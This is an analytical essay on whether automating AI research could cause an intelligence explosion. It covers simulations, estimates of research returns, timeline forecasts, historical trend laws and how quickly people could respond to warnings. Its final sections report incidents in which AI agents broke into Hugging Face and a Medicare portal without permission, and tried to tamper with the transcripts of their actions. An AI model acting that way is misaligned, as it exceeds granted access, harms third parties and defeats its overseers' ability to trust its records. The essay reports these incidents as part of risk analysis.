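The simulation picks a random value for each input, doubles the software again and again, and calculates how long every doubling takes. After each doubling it lowers $r$ a little, so that $r$ reaches zero when software reaches its limits. With the median values, $r$ falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance, which is less than two years' worth of progress, and research then begins to slow down. Across all the runs, the results are:

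| Progress, in years at the 2020–2024 pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 or more | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and warns against trusting even the rounded figures. Three years is about the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from the first ChatGPT to OpenAI's o3 reasoning model.

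The years in the table count progress from both software and chips. Forethought assumes that each contributed half of past progress, so with the number of chips fixed, three years of progress require six years' worth of software progress. At a constant pace, the company therefore needs a software speed-up of 6x to fit three years into one, and 20x to fit ten. Under Forethought's assumptions, the initial speed-up has a 60% chance of being at least 6x and a 17% chance of being at least 20x. These probabilities are close to the full simulation's one-year results, so the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down seem to roughly cancel out over a year.

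The headline result depends mostly on the initial speed-up, which Forethought estimated from a simple formula and a few researchers' guesses. The feedback loop matters more over short periods. Without it, the chance of fitting three years into four months would be about 21% instead of 41%, and fitting ten years into four months would be impossible.

Forethought also tried a version in which AI assistance builds up gradually over five years, so researchers use up some of the easy improvements first. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of fitting in ten years rose to 32%, probably because this version starts earlier, when Forethought assumes a higher $r$ and more distant limits. Neither version can fit thirty years into one unless software can improve by 30 orders of magnitude or someone finds a radically different way to make progress.

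Holding the number of chips constant makes these estimates conservative. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes research in other sectors and lets higher economic output pay for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. As with the earlier models that reach infinity, the date is less informative than the direction of the effect. Feedback through chips and the economy can keep growth accelerating when software alone would not, though it works more slowly.

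### Whether research would keep accelerating

The estimates of $r$ behind the 17-month example come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimated how many times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of research effort in three subfields of AI, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues give a 90% interval of 1.069 to 3.212 for language models. Their intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include 1, with one running from 0.727 to 2.094 and the other from 0.380 to 2.708.

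An interval that includes 1 is compatible with opposite outcomes. The table shows what the ends of the narrower of those two intervals would mean for a company whose first doubling of software quality after full automation takes 4.5 months, with $\lambda$ still at 1.40.

| Returns to research effort | Second doubling takes | Fifth doubling takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.727 | 6.5 months | 19 months |
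| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2.094 | 2.7 months | 18 days |

All three central estimates are above 1, so on this analysis acceleration is more likely than not in each subfield. But the intervals cover only the uncertainty within the model, and some of the larger problems are outside it.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in the field. This misses ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. They also had only average rates of software progress, so they had to assume a constant rate. The resulting errors can bias $r$ in either direction. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which makes $r$ look too low, while ignoring the rapid growth of computing power over the same period makes it look too high.

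As a check, Ho and Whitfill looked at OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Its computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while software efficiency in language models improved at 1.1. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, then

$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

which is slightly below 1. This method has its own flaw, since OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere, and counting that research would probably raise $r$.

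The biggest correction is for a fixed number of chips. In the past, researchers and chips increased together, but in a software-driven explosion only the researchers would. If labour makes up a third of research effort and can partly replace computing power, only a third of the measured returns remain. That lowers the central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and progress would fade. The size of this correction is uncertain because Whitfill and Wu got conflicting results for how well labour replaces computing power.

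#### Where Forethought's 1.2 comes from

Forethought starts from a similar estimate for computer vision and also reduces it for fixed hardware, yet ends up with a median above 1:

| Adjustment | $r$ after it |
| --- | --- |
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More capable AI researchers are worth more than additional copies | 2.8 |
| Software also improves after initial training | 4 |
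| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware with new, easy ideas to find | 1.7 |
| Returns fall by 2030 as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

Together, the two reductions for fixed hardware leave 42% of the value, which isn't far from Ho and Whitfill's one third. Forethought gets a higher result because it first almost triples the estimate to account for better capabilities and later training. Without those two increases, the hardware reductions would lower the estimate from 1.4 to about 0.6.

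The factor of two for capabilities is a judgment between the 1.7 that small machine-learning experiments suggest and the 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Whether research would accelerate depends heavily on how many ordinary AI researchers one smarter AI researcher is worth, which nobody has measured well. Ho and Whitfill don't expect more analysis of the same historical data to help much. They propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve algorithms.

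### How close today's systems are

These estimates of $r$ describe research after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the feedback loop is while people still do much of the work. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems are enough to make progress speed up even if the supply of human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stops growing. This requires

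$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $u$ is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. If $r$ is 1, $u$ has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, which is also the threshold Cunningham and colleagues give. They estimate that $u$ has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop is about 60% as strong as it would need to be.

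However, the gap is uncertain. With the central estimate of $r$ for language models, 1.9, the threshold would be about 8%, and AI systems would already have passed it. But the 9% comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity, and if engineers overestimate those gains, the true figure is lower. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and present it as a first draft. They see several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

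Cunningham and colleagues also see good evidence that $u$ is rising, so a 9% average since coding agents first appeared may understate the effect of the newest models. Chan and colleagues think these models are probably approaching the threshold.

This is consistent with the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, because a company below the threshold can still speed up as long as it keeps adding chips and people. If it stopped adding them, its progress would gradually slow down, even with AI's help. A company above the threshold could keep accelerating without adding more, though only very slowly if it were just past the threshold.

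Progress might also speed up unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI systems might make ten years' worth of progress in a year at tasks like coding and parts of mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and much less at work that needs scarce data or slow real-world feedback.

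### When full automation might arrive

Forecasts of the date have changed a lot in twenty months, as those of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, show.

In the group's April 2025 takeoff forecast, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its median estimates add up to 118 years of human-only software research done in about nine months. Forethought's model gives roughly a 20% chance of a faster explosion. The 118 years aren't comparable with the years in Forethought's table, because the later years of the 118 each contain much less progress than a year at the 2020–2024 pace.

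By December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had moved the median date for full automation of coding from 2027–2028 to 2032, mostly because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. The model has three stages. First, AI systems take over coding, on a date the model predicts by extrapolating time horizons. Next, they develop research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until they match the best human researcher. After that, they improve themselves without human help. Each doubling of their abilities then takes less time than the last if their taste improves faster than good ideas run out.

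Forethought extrapolates how quickly software becomes more efficient, whereas this model extrapolates how good AI systems are at choosing what to try, and also includes growth in the supply of chips. With Eli Lifland's inputs, it gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out automation of chip production and the wider economy. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on dates.

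The dates soon moved later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in AI 2027, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they thought 75% was more accurate. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on coding uplift and revenue, which brought the dates only slightly closer.

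#### The November revision

Then METR published its estimate for Anthropic. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher, a system that makes human researchers unnecessary, would probably arrive in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. They called METR's report the biggest single reason for the change. They also compared several ways of estimating the date:

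| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their own labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
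| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up now | February 2027 |

The methods agree more closely than one might expect, but they aren't independent. Most rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves, so if Anthropic's progress is less impressive than it looks, several of the dates will be too early. But the first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates earlier.

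The February date is especially sensitive to the speed-up estimates. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the model predicted a later date. A rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than in most simulations that reach 1.7x in November. METR's own estimate is so uncertain that the date could move a long way without any new theory.

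Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. This is partly a forecast of how much progress can fit into a short time. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2027, the step from AI research to virtually all other cognitive tasks must happen within about six months for the forecast to come true.

All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. The forecasters think companies and governments should slow it, so their forecast is partly a warning about what happens if they don't. If an international agreement paused the largest projects next spring, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher and the forecast would still not have been wrong.

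Some people who agree with the direction of the revision think it goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. Without a slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Researchers who expect less

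Many experts have given much later dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined human-level AI. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether respondents were asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability, which suggests that many had no settled view.

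The academics answered about three years before METR's investigation at Anthropic, and many might answer differently now. Even the earlier median is two decades later than Lifland and colleagues' date of 2027, but human-level AI is a broader milestone than the automation of AI research. Someone could answer 2047 because they expect AI research to need people until the 2040s. They could also expect AI research to be fully automated soon but think that limited computing power will keep the speed-up small, or that faster AI research won't help much in law or medicine. The median doesn't show which of these reasons people had.

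Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI systems become very good at coding and gradually turn into autonomous researchers. Their predictions diverged after that point. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Even so, 20 of the 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

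Neither group is an ideal judge. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they work for firms that benefit from high expectations. Academics have less at stake but also less information. The sample is also small, and of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

Other doubters question how much progress would follow automation. Forethought cites the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who are sceptical that a software explosion would produce more than a tenfold gain in algorithmic progress. Forethought counts a gain of that size as about one year of AI progress.

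Evidence about one disagreement may have little bearing on the other. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has slowed development, Lifland and colleagues will probably have been wrong about the date. Forethought's 60% estimate will be no less plausible, because it applies only to the period after full automation arrives.

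## What does a smooth past trend tell us about the future pace?

A common argument for expecting AI progress to stay manageable is based on the past trend and needs no model of research. AI systems have improved fairly smoothly for years, so they will probably keep improving at about the same pace, which would leave people time to react. Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but they also describe the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady", and an explosion as a break from it.

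A smooth past trend doesn't imply that progress will continue at the same pace. Throughout the smooth years, AI companies were adding researchers and computing power at a fairly steady rate. The trend therefore shows what happens when research inputs grow at that rate, but not what would happen if AI systems made research effort grow much faster.

### A law in time and a law in effort

Economists have the same problem with the falling costs of manufactured goods, for which they have two rival rules. Moore's law, in its general form, is that a product's cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Wright's law is that cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright, who later ran US aircraft production in the Second World War, proposed it for aeroplanes in 1936. If $c$ is the cost of one unit and $X$ is the number of units produced so far, the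 two laws are

$$c = c_0 e^{-at} \qquad\qquad c = c_0 X^{-b}$$

Now suppose that cumulative production grows at a constant rate $g$ (a growth rate here, no longer the capability function), so that $X = e^{gt}$. Then $\ln X = gt$, and Wright's law becomes

$$c = c_0 e^{-bgt}$$

This is Moore's law with $a = bg$. As long as $g$ stays constant, the two laws give the same cost at every date, so no statistical test can tell them apart.

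AI research has the same structure, with research effort in place of production and rising ability in place of falling cost. Suppose a company's cumulative research effort and the ability of its AI systems have both doubled every year for ten years. One forecaster concludes that ability doubles every year, and another that it doubles whenever cumulative effort does. Both rules fit all ten years. Then AI systems take over much of the research, and cumulative effort starts doubling every three months. The first forecaster expects ability to double over the next year, while the second expects it to grow sixteenfold.

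Even a century of steady growth wouldn't show which forecaster is right, because their predictions differ only once $g$ changes. The first then predicts a progress multiplier of 1x whatever happens to effort, while the second predicts a multiplier equal to the new growth rate of cumulative effort divided by the old one, which is 4x here.

Even under the second law, a single increase in effort speeds up progress only temporarily. If the company doubles its research staff overnight and then goes back to growing as before, the pace doubles at first but falls to about 1.33x after one year and 1.14x after two, as cumulative effort grows to match the larger staff. In total, the company gains one extra year of progress. To keep the pace at 2x, it has to keep its cumulative effort growing twice as fast as before.

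### Costs in 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law, Moore's law and several others on 62 products, including aluminium, beer and transistors. For each product, they fitted each law to the data available up to some past year and checked its forecasts against what happened later. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

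The two laws nearly tied because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which made them nearly the same law. Nagy and colleagues checked this by calculating the exponent $b$ that each product should have if $a = bg$, and it closely matched the measured one. They also tried a law that combined time and production. It fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it, and they took this as a sign of how hard it is to separate learning from outside causes. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

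Either law works for forecasting a technology whose production keeps growing steadily. But the success of Moore's law in these tests is not evidence that costs fall with time regardless of what people do, because the data contain very few cases in which production growth changed enough to test that.

Wright's law also has a practical disadvantage that doesn't show up in the tests. It gives the cost at a given level of production, so forecasting the cost in a given year requires forecasting production first. For AI, that would mean predicting how fast research effort will grow, which is what people disagree about.

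### When production jumped

In peacetime, lower costs also lead people to buy more, so a correlation between production and cost doesn't show which drives the other. To tell the laws apart, economists need a period in which production changed sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. A wartime review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory", and the armed forces bought what the battlefield required.

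Wartime production also rose, levelled off and fell, so it didn't track the calendar the way exponential growth does. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September, fell sharply by the following spring and never fully recovered. Labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously, even while monthly output was falling.

Lafond and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in cost went with accumulated production and how much with a steady trend over time. They did this for three sets of data:

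| What the data measure | Number of series | Share of the fall in cost that followed time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products early and late in the war | 523 | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 7 | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues concluded that production experience and the time trend mattered about equally, but this split is rough. Products varied a lot, and for contract prices the effect of experience disappeared when they allowed each branch its own time trend. The results also depend on guesses about how much each factory had made before the war, although no plausible guess raised the time trend's share above about 70%.

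If AI progress split in half the same way and research effort began growing four times as fast, the multiplier would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 = 2.5$$

which is between the two forecasters' answers. But aeroplanes are a distant comparison, and the time trend in the study isn't really an effect of time. It stands for everything that made production cheaper without coming from experience with the product itself, such as ideas from other industries. In AI, the equivalent would include better chips and research done elsewhere. If AI systems sped those up too, the "time" half would also go faster.

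Rocket launches are a more recent case. According to Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to under $3,900 in 2025. The amount launched each year grew 4% a year from 2000 to 2019, and 31% a year after that. They fitted Wright's law to the data up to 2015 and forecast the next ten years, and actual costs stayed within the best version's margin of error until 2023. They still concluded that their method probably underestimates future falls in cost, because it has to rely on growth rates from a slower period.

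The exponent also changed. Each doubling of cumulative payload lowered costs by about 17% during the Cold War and 44% afterwards. So a forecaster who correctly based predictions on effort rather than calendar time, and knew how much people would launch, would still have been wrong to assume that each doubling would always lower costs by the same percentage.

### Steady progress from growing effort

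The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, one of the longest smooth trends in technology. To estimate the research effort behind this trend, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. The number of researchers the money could pay for rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

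Chips were improving at the same rate at the end of the period as in 1971, even though research effort had grown 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Counting research spending more narrowly or more broadly gives factors of 8 and 26. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming, where crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year while research effort rose from threefold to more than 25-fold, depending on the crop and on which research they counted.

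The line was straight because two trends happened to cancel out. If the companies had stopped adding researchers in 1990, it would have bent downwards, and if they had added researchers much faster, it would probably have bent upwards. Someone who looked only at the number of transistors would have had no reason to expect either change.

The figures that show falling research productivity in chips also support the case for an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about four times and chip density more than twenty times, or roughly five doublings of density for every doubling of effort. In the growth equation for AI software, steady progress at those rates would mean that $\lambda/\beta$, the returns to research effort, was about 5. If doubling the density of chips had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated, even though ideas were getting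 harder to find. But the researchers were people, so their number didn't double with chip density. This supports Yudkowsky's answer to the objection that Intel had to keep investing more in each generation of chips, although denser chips wouldn't necessarily have provided research labour in proportion.

### AI algorithms that improve with scale

The record of AI software is similarly ambiguous. A 2024 estimate found that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a doubling every eight months. People often read this as the rate at which researchers discover improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gain by training small language models with and without the period's main innovations. Together, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times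 as efficient. Even with estimates from other research for better data and other improvements they couldn't test, the total was below 100.

Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the missing gain depends on scale. Until 2017, most language models used the LSTM design, which the Transformer then replaced. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the computing power of an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. The researchers extrapolated this widening gap to the training budgets of 2017, where it reached about 77x, and then to the much larger budgets of 2023. By then, the switch to Transformers and a better way of dividing computing power between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

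If an improvement helps more at larger scales, algorithms look better every year that training budgets grow, even if nobody discovers anything new. Developers found the Transformer once, and its advantage over the LSTM kept growing because they kept using more computing power to train models. The computing budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so progress that depended on computing power would have looked almost the same as progress that depended on time.

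The measured pace of algorithmic progress even depends on what people compare the new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that use only part of the model for each piece of text, a design called mixture of experts. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x over the same years, so that comparison shows no progress.

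This doesn't make an explosion more likely. If algorithms improved mostly because training runs grew, a company that automated its research but had a fixed number of chips would lose a large part of the trend it hoped to speed up. The smooth record doesn't guarantee that progress will stay slow or that it will stay fast. However, the evidence for the role of scale comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, and the 88% figure relies on a long extrapolation. LSTMs might also do better at large scale if researchers tuned them as much as they have tuned Transformers. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

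### The defence of continuity

People who expect AI progress to be continuous don't necessarily expect it to be slow. In the best-known defence of continuity, *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Before anyone builds an AI system that is excellent at improving AI, someone will have built one that is mediocre at it. That system will already be useful and speed things up, so the world will change a great deal before the most powerful systems arrive.

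Christiano turned this into a prediction about the world economy: output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and will double in eight years before it doubles in two. He calls this a slow takeoff, and gave about a one in three chance of a faster one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes the prediction in a summary of his later debate with Yudkowsky.

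His slow takeoff is an acceleration. If the doublings took 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, the economy's growth rate would rise from 9% to 100% a year within 15 years. His condition also allows a more abrupt change, because the one-year doubling could begin as soon as the four-year doubling ended. But it requires the world economy to grow by an average of 19% a year for four years first, which nobody would miss. Output might respond to AI much later than research does, however, and a company could go through several generations of AI systems before the growth statistics changed.

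#### Jumps in past technologies

There is also historical evidence for continuity. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, examined 38 technological trends for sudden jumps. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, if a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five, a jump of 95 years.

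AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier pace, but many were in trends too irregular to predict the next point. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. One was the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. The researchers deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so ordinary trends should have fewer. The two AI trends they examined, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts judged that jumps of more than about ten years are rare, and that the arguments for treating advanced AI as an exception were not compelling.

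The Transformer, the largest innovation that Gundlach and colleagues identified, would not count as a jump of ten years either. Its 77-fold gain in efficiency equals a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the average pace in the 2024 estimate.

The results depend on what people expected the trend to do, however. The size of British warships made 17 jumps of ten years or more, on two measures, if one assumes that it should have grown linearly or exponentially. If one assumes a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a finite date, there were no jumps at all. The warships stayed close to a smooth curve that was heading for infinite size in the late 1860s. (Nothing of the kind happened, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the largest of that period.)

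A trend can also change speed without a large jump. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year until the discoveries of the late 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. AI Impacts found similar changes of pace in the speed records of cars and aircraft.

#### Smooth in which variable?

Yudkowsky replies that progress can be smooth in some variable and still be very fast in calendar time, as in his own early series of chip doublings, which was steady in the researchers' subjective time. Commenters on the debate gave the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its strength may have risen gradually for the people who tested it every week inside the company, but everyone else saw a sudden leap. The commenters also objected that people can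 nearly always find some measure that was smooth after the fact, but such a measure is useful for forecasting only if people can pick it beforehand.

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares fast, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is steep. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* likewise treats a discontinuous takeoff and a fast, continuous one as separate possibilities. Ord gives the mathematical example $dA/dt = A \ln A$. In this equation, capability, $A$, never jumps or becomes infinite in finite time, but its growth rate, $\ln A$, rises without limit.

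The way that AI Impacts measured jumps shows how little continuity restricts the calendar. If research runs at a multiplier of $m$ for $T$ years, it gets ahead of the old trend by

$$(m - 1) \times T \text{ years}$$

A company that makes ten years of progress in a single year is nine years ahead of the past trend, which is too little to count even as a moderate jump. Forethought estimates about a 20% chance of such a year after full automation. Even if AI Impacts is right that larger jumps are rare, that is no reason to think Forethought's estimate is too high.

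If a dangerous ability is four years of research away at the reference pace, it probably won't appear after only one more year's worth, because past progress was smooth and technologies rarely skipped that far ahead. Those four years of research would take four calendar years at the reference pace, about 28 months at 1.7x and less than five months at 10x. We can't use the past trend to predict the multiplier, because the multiplier hardly changed over that period.

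### Whether a bend gives enough warning

How safely people can rely on the trend until it bends depends on how long they take to be sure that it has bent. Suppose ability doubles every six months at the reference pace, and a measurement can be off by a factor of two in either direction. A careful observer might then ignore any departure from the trend until it exceeds a factor of four. A factor of four is two doublings, or one year of extra progress at the reference pace. If progress runs at $m$ times the reference pace for a calendar time $T$, the extra progress is $(m-1) \times T$, so she notices once this reaches one year.

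| Pace after the bend | Calendar time until she notices | Research done by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5x | 2 years | 3 years' worth |
| 2x | 1 year | 2 years' worth |
| 5x | 3 months | 1.25 years' worth |
| 10x | about 6 weeks | 1.1 years' worth |

She notices a large speed-up sooner than a small one, but in every row researchers have made more than a year's worth of progress before she notices. METR's assessment of Anthropic roughly matches the second row, since it relied on about a year of scores.

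A pace that keeps rising is harder to detect, because most of the extra progress comes late. In the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues, software quality doubles six times in about 15 months, which would take 27 months at the original pace. Software is then about a year ahead of its old trend, but only about two months remain before research reaches ten times its original pace. With better measurements, the observer might need only three months of extra progress to be sure. She would then notice after the third doubling, about ten and a half months in, with more than six months left.

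She would also have to work out what caused the bend. A one-time improvement, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can produce a steeper straight line that is just as predictable as the old one, whereas a feedback loop keeps bending the line upward. The two look the same after the first bend, and she may not have time to wait for a second.

Wright's law is a reason to watch the inputs as well. If progress depends on effort, the growth of effort should change before the ability curve visibly leaves its old trend, as the growth in rocket payloads changed before forecasters could rely on a new trend in cost. For AI, the relevant inputs are how much of the research AI systems do and how fast the total amount of useful research is growing. These figures are harder to interpret than test scores, and much of the information exists only inside the companies automating their research. Chan and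 colleagues therefore propose that governments consider requiring companies to report the extent of automation and the pace of progress, partly to detect the start of an explosion.

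## Do warnings and human responses speed up too?

People who notice that AI progress is speeding up still need time to respond. The response lag is the calendar time between a warning and when an effective measure takes hold. If the lag is $L$ and research runs at a constant multiplier of $m$, AI systems gain $m \times L$ of progress before the measure makes a difference. If people responded ten times as fast whenever research went ten times as fast, the two changes would cancel out. AI will probably speed up some parts of the response that much, but not all of them.

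### Warnings from tests and from use

People can learn that an AI system is dangerous by testing it or by using it. Researchers can test every new version as soon as they finish it, so test results can keep pace with research however fast it moves. Learning from use takes calendar time, because a company has to put the system to work, something has to go wrong, and someone has to trace the harm back to the system.

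Suppose people discover a certain kind of harm about once a calendar month. At the reference pace, they see twelve cases for each year's worth of research. At 1.7x they see about seven, and at 10x just over one. If researchers instead ran a test after every month's worth of research, they would get twelve results per year's worth of research at any of these speeds.

More users, or AI agents that act more independently, would lead to more harm per month, which could make up for the missing warnings. But the number of cases would have to grow in proportion to the multiplier, and some harms take a fixed time to show. If doctors need six months to notice that a chatbot is making some of its users ill, at 10x they will be describing a system that is five years of progress out of date.

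Tests can't fully replace this experience. They find only the dangers somebody thought to test for, and careful tests are slow. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, in which a company at 10x would make about two years of progress. Chan and colleagues also note that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee. They describe an incident that came to light in July 2026. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. If agents succeed at that, a test may produce no warning.

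### Bigger steps between releases

Ord adds that if AI speeds up AI research, each new release could be a larger jump in capability, and society would lose its chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. Suppose a company releases a model every six months. At 1x, each model is half a year of progress ahead of the last. At 10x, it is five years ahead, and the public never uses anything in between.

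The company could instead release a model every 18 days. That would keep the steps as small as before, but people would have only 18 days with each model before the next one arrived. Either way, they get a tenth as much experience for each year of progress.

How much people lose depends on what the intermediate systems could have taught them. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that experimenting with earlier systems helps only if their dangers resemble those of later systems. An AI system with twice human capabilities might not fail in the same way as one far beyond human level. The essay also guesses, from a few examples, that when progress is slow, researchers may take each small step without carefully evaluating the risks, whereas people might halt a project that clearly threatened a fast takeoff. But they would need a warning to recognise such a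 project in time.

### The Medicare breach

Before a warning leads to an effective measure, people have to notice the problem, tell those who can act, work out what it means, decide what to do and carry out the decision. These steps are unusually easy to follow in a case from Australia, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) compiles a timeline from them.

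OpenAI had asked an internal agent to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures, and the government said that the agent had not accessed any personal information.

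| Step | What happened | What AI could speed up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days later | Reading logs and flagging suspicious actions |
| Disclose | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days after that | Writing the report, but not the company's decision to send it |
| Interpret | Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and officials had a technical briefing on 22 September | Reproducing the attack and working out what the agent did |
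| Decide | The Prime Minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email, and the Prime Minister announced it on 24 September | Preparing options, but not agreement among people with authority |
| Carry out | The government had closed the portal and moved its data by the time of the announcement | Repairing software, but not much of the physical work |

The last three steps overlapped, since staff were already working on repairs before they had confirmed the vulnerability. The announcement came 97 days after the breach, and OpenAI told the government nothing for the first 83. Most of the delay therefore came from the period before OpenAI told the government, which legal reporting deadlines are meant to shorten, rather than from slow politicians.

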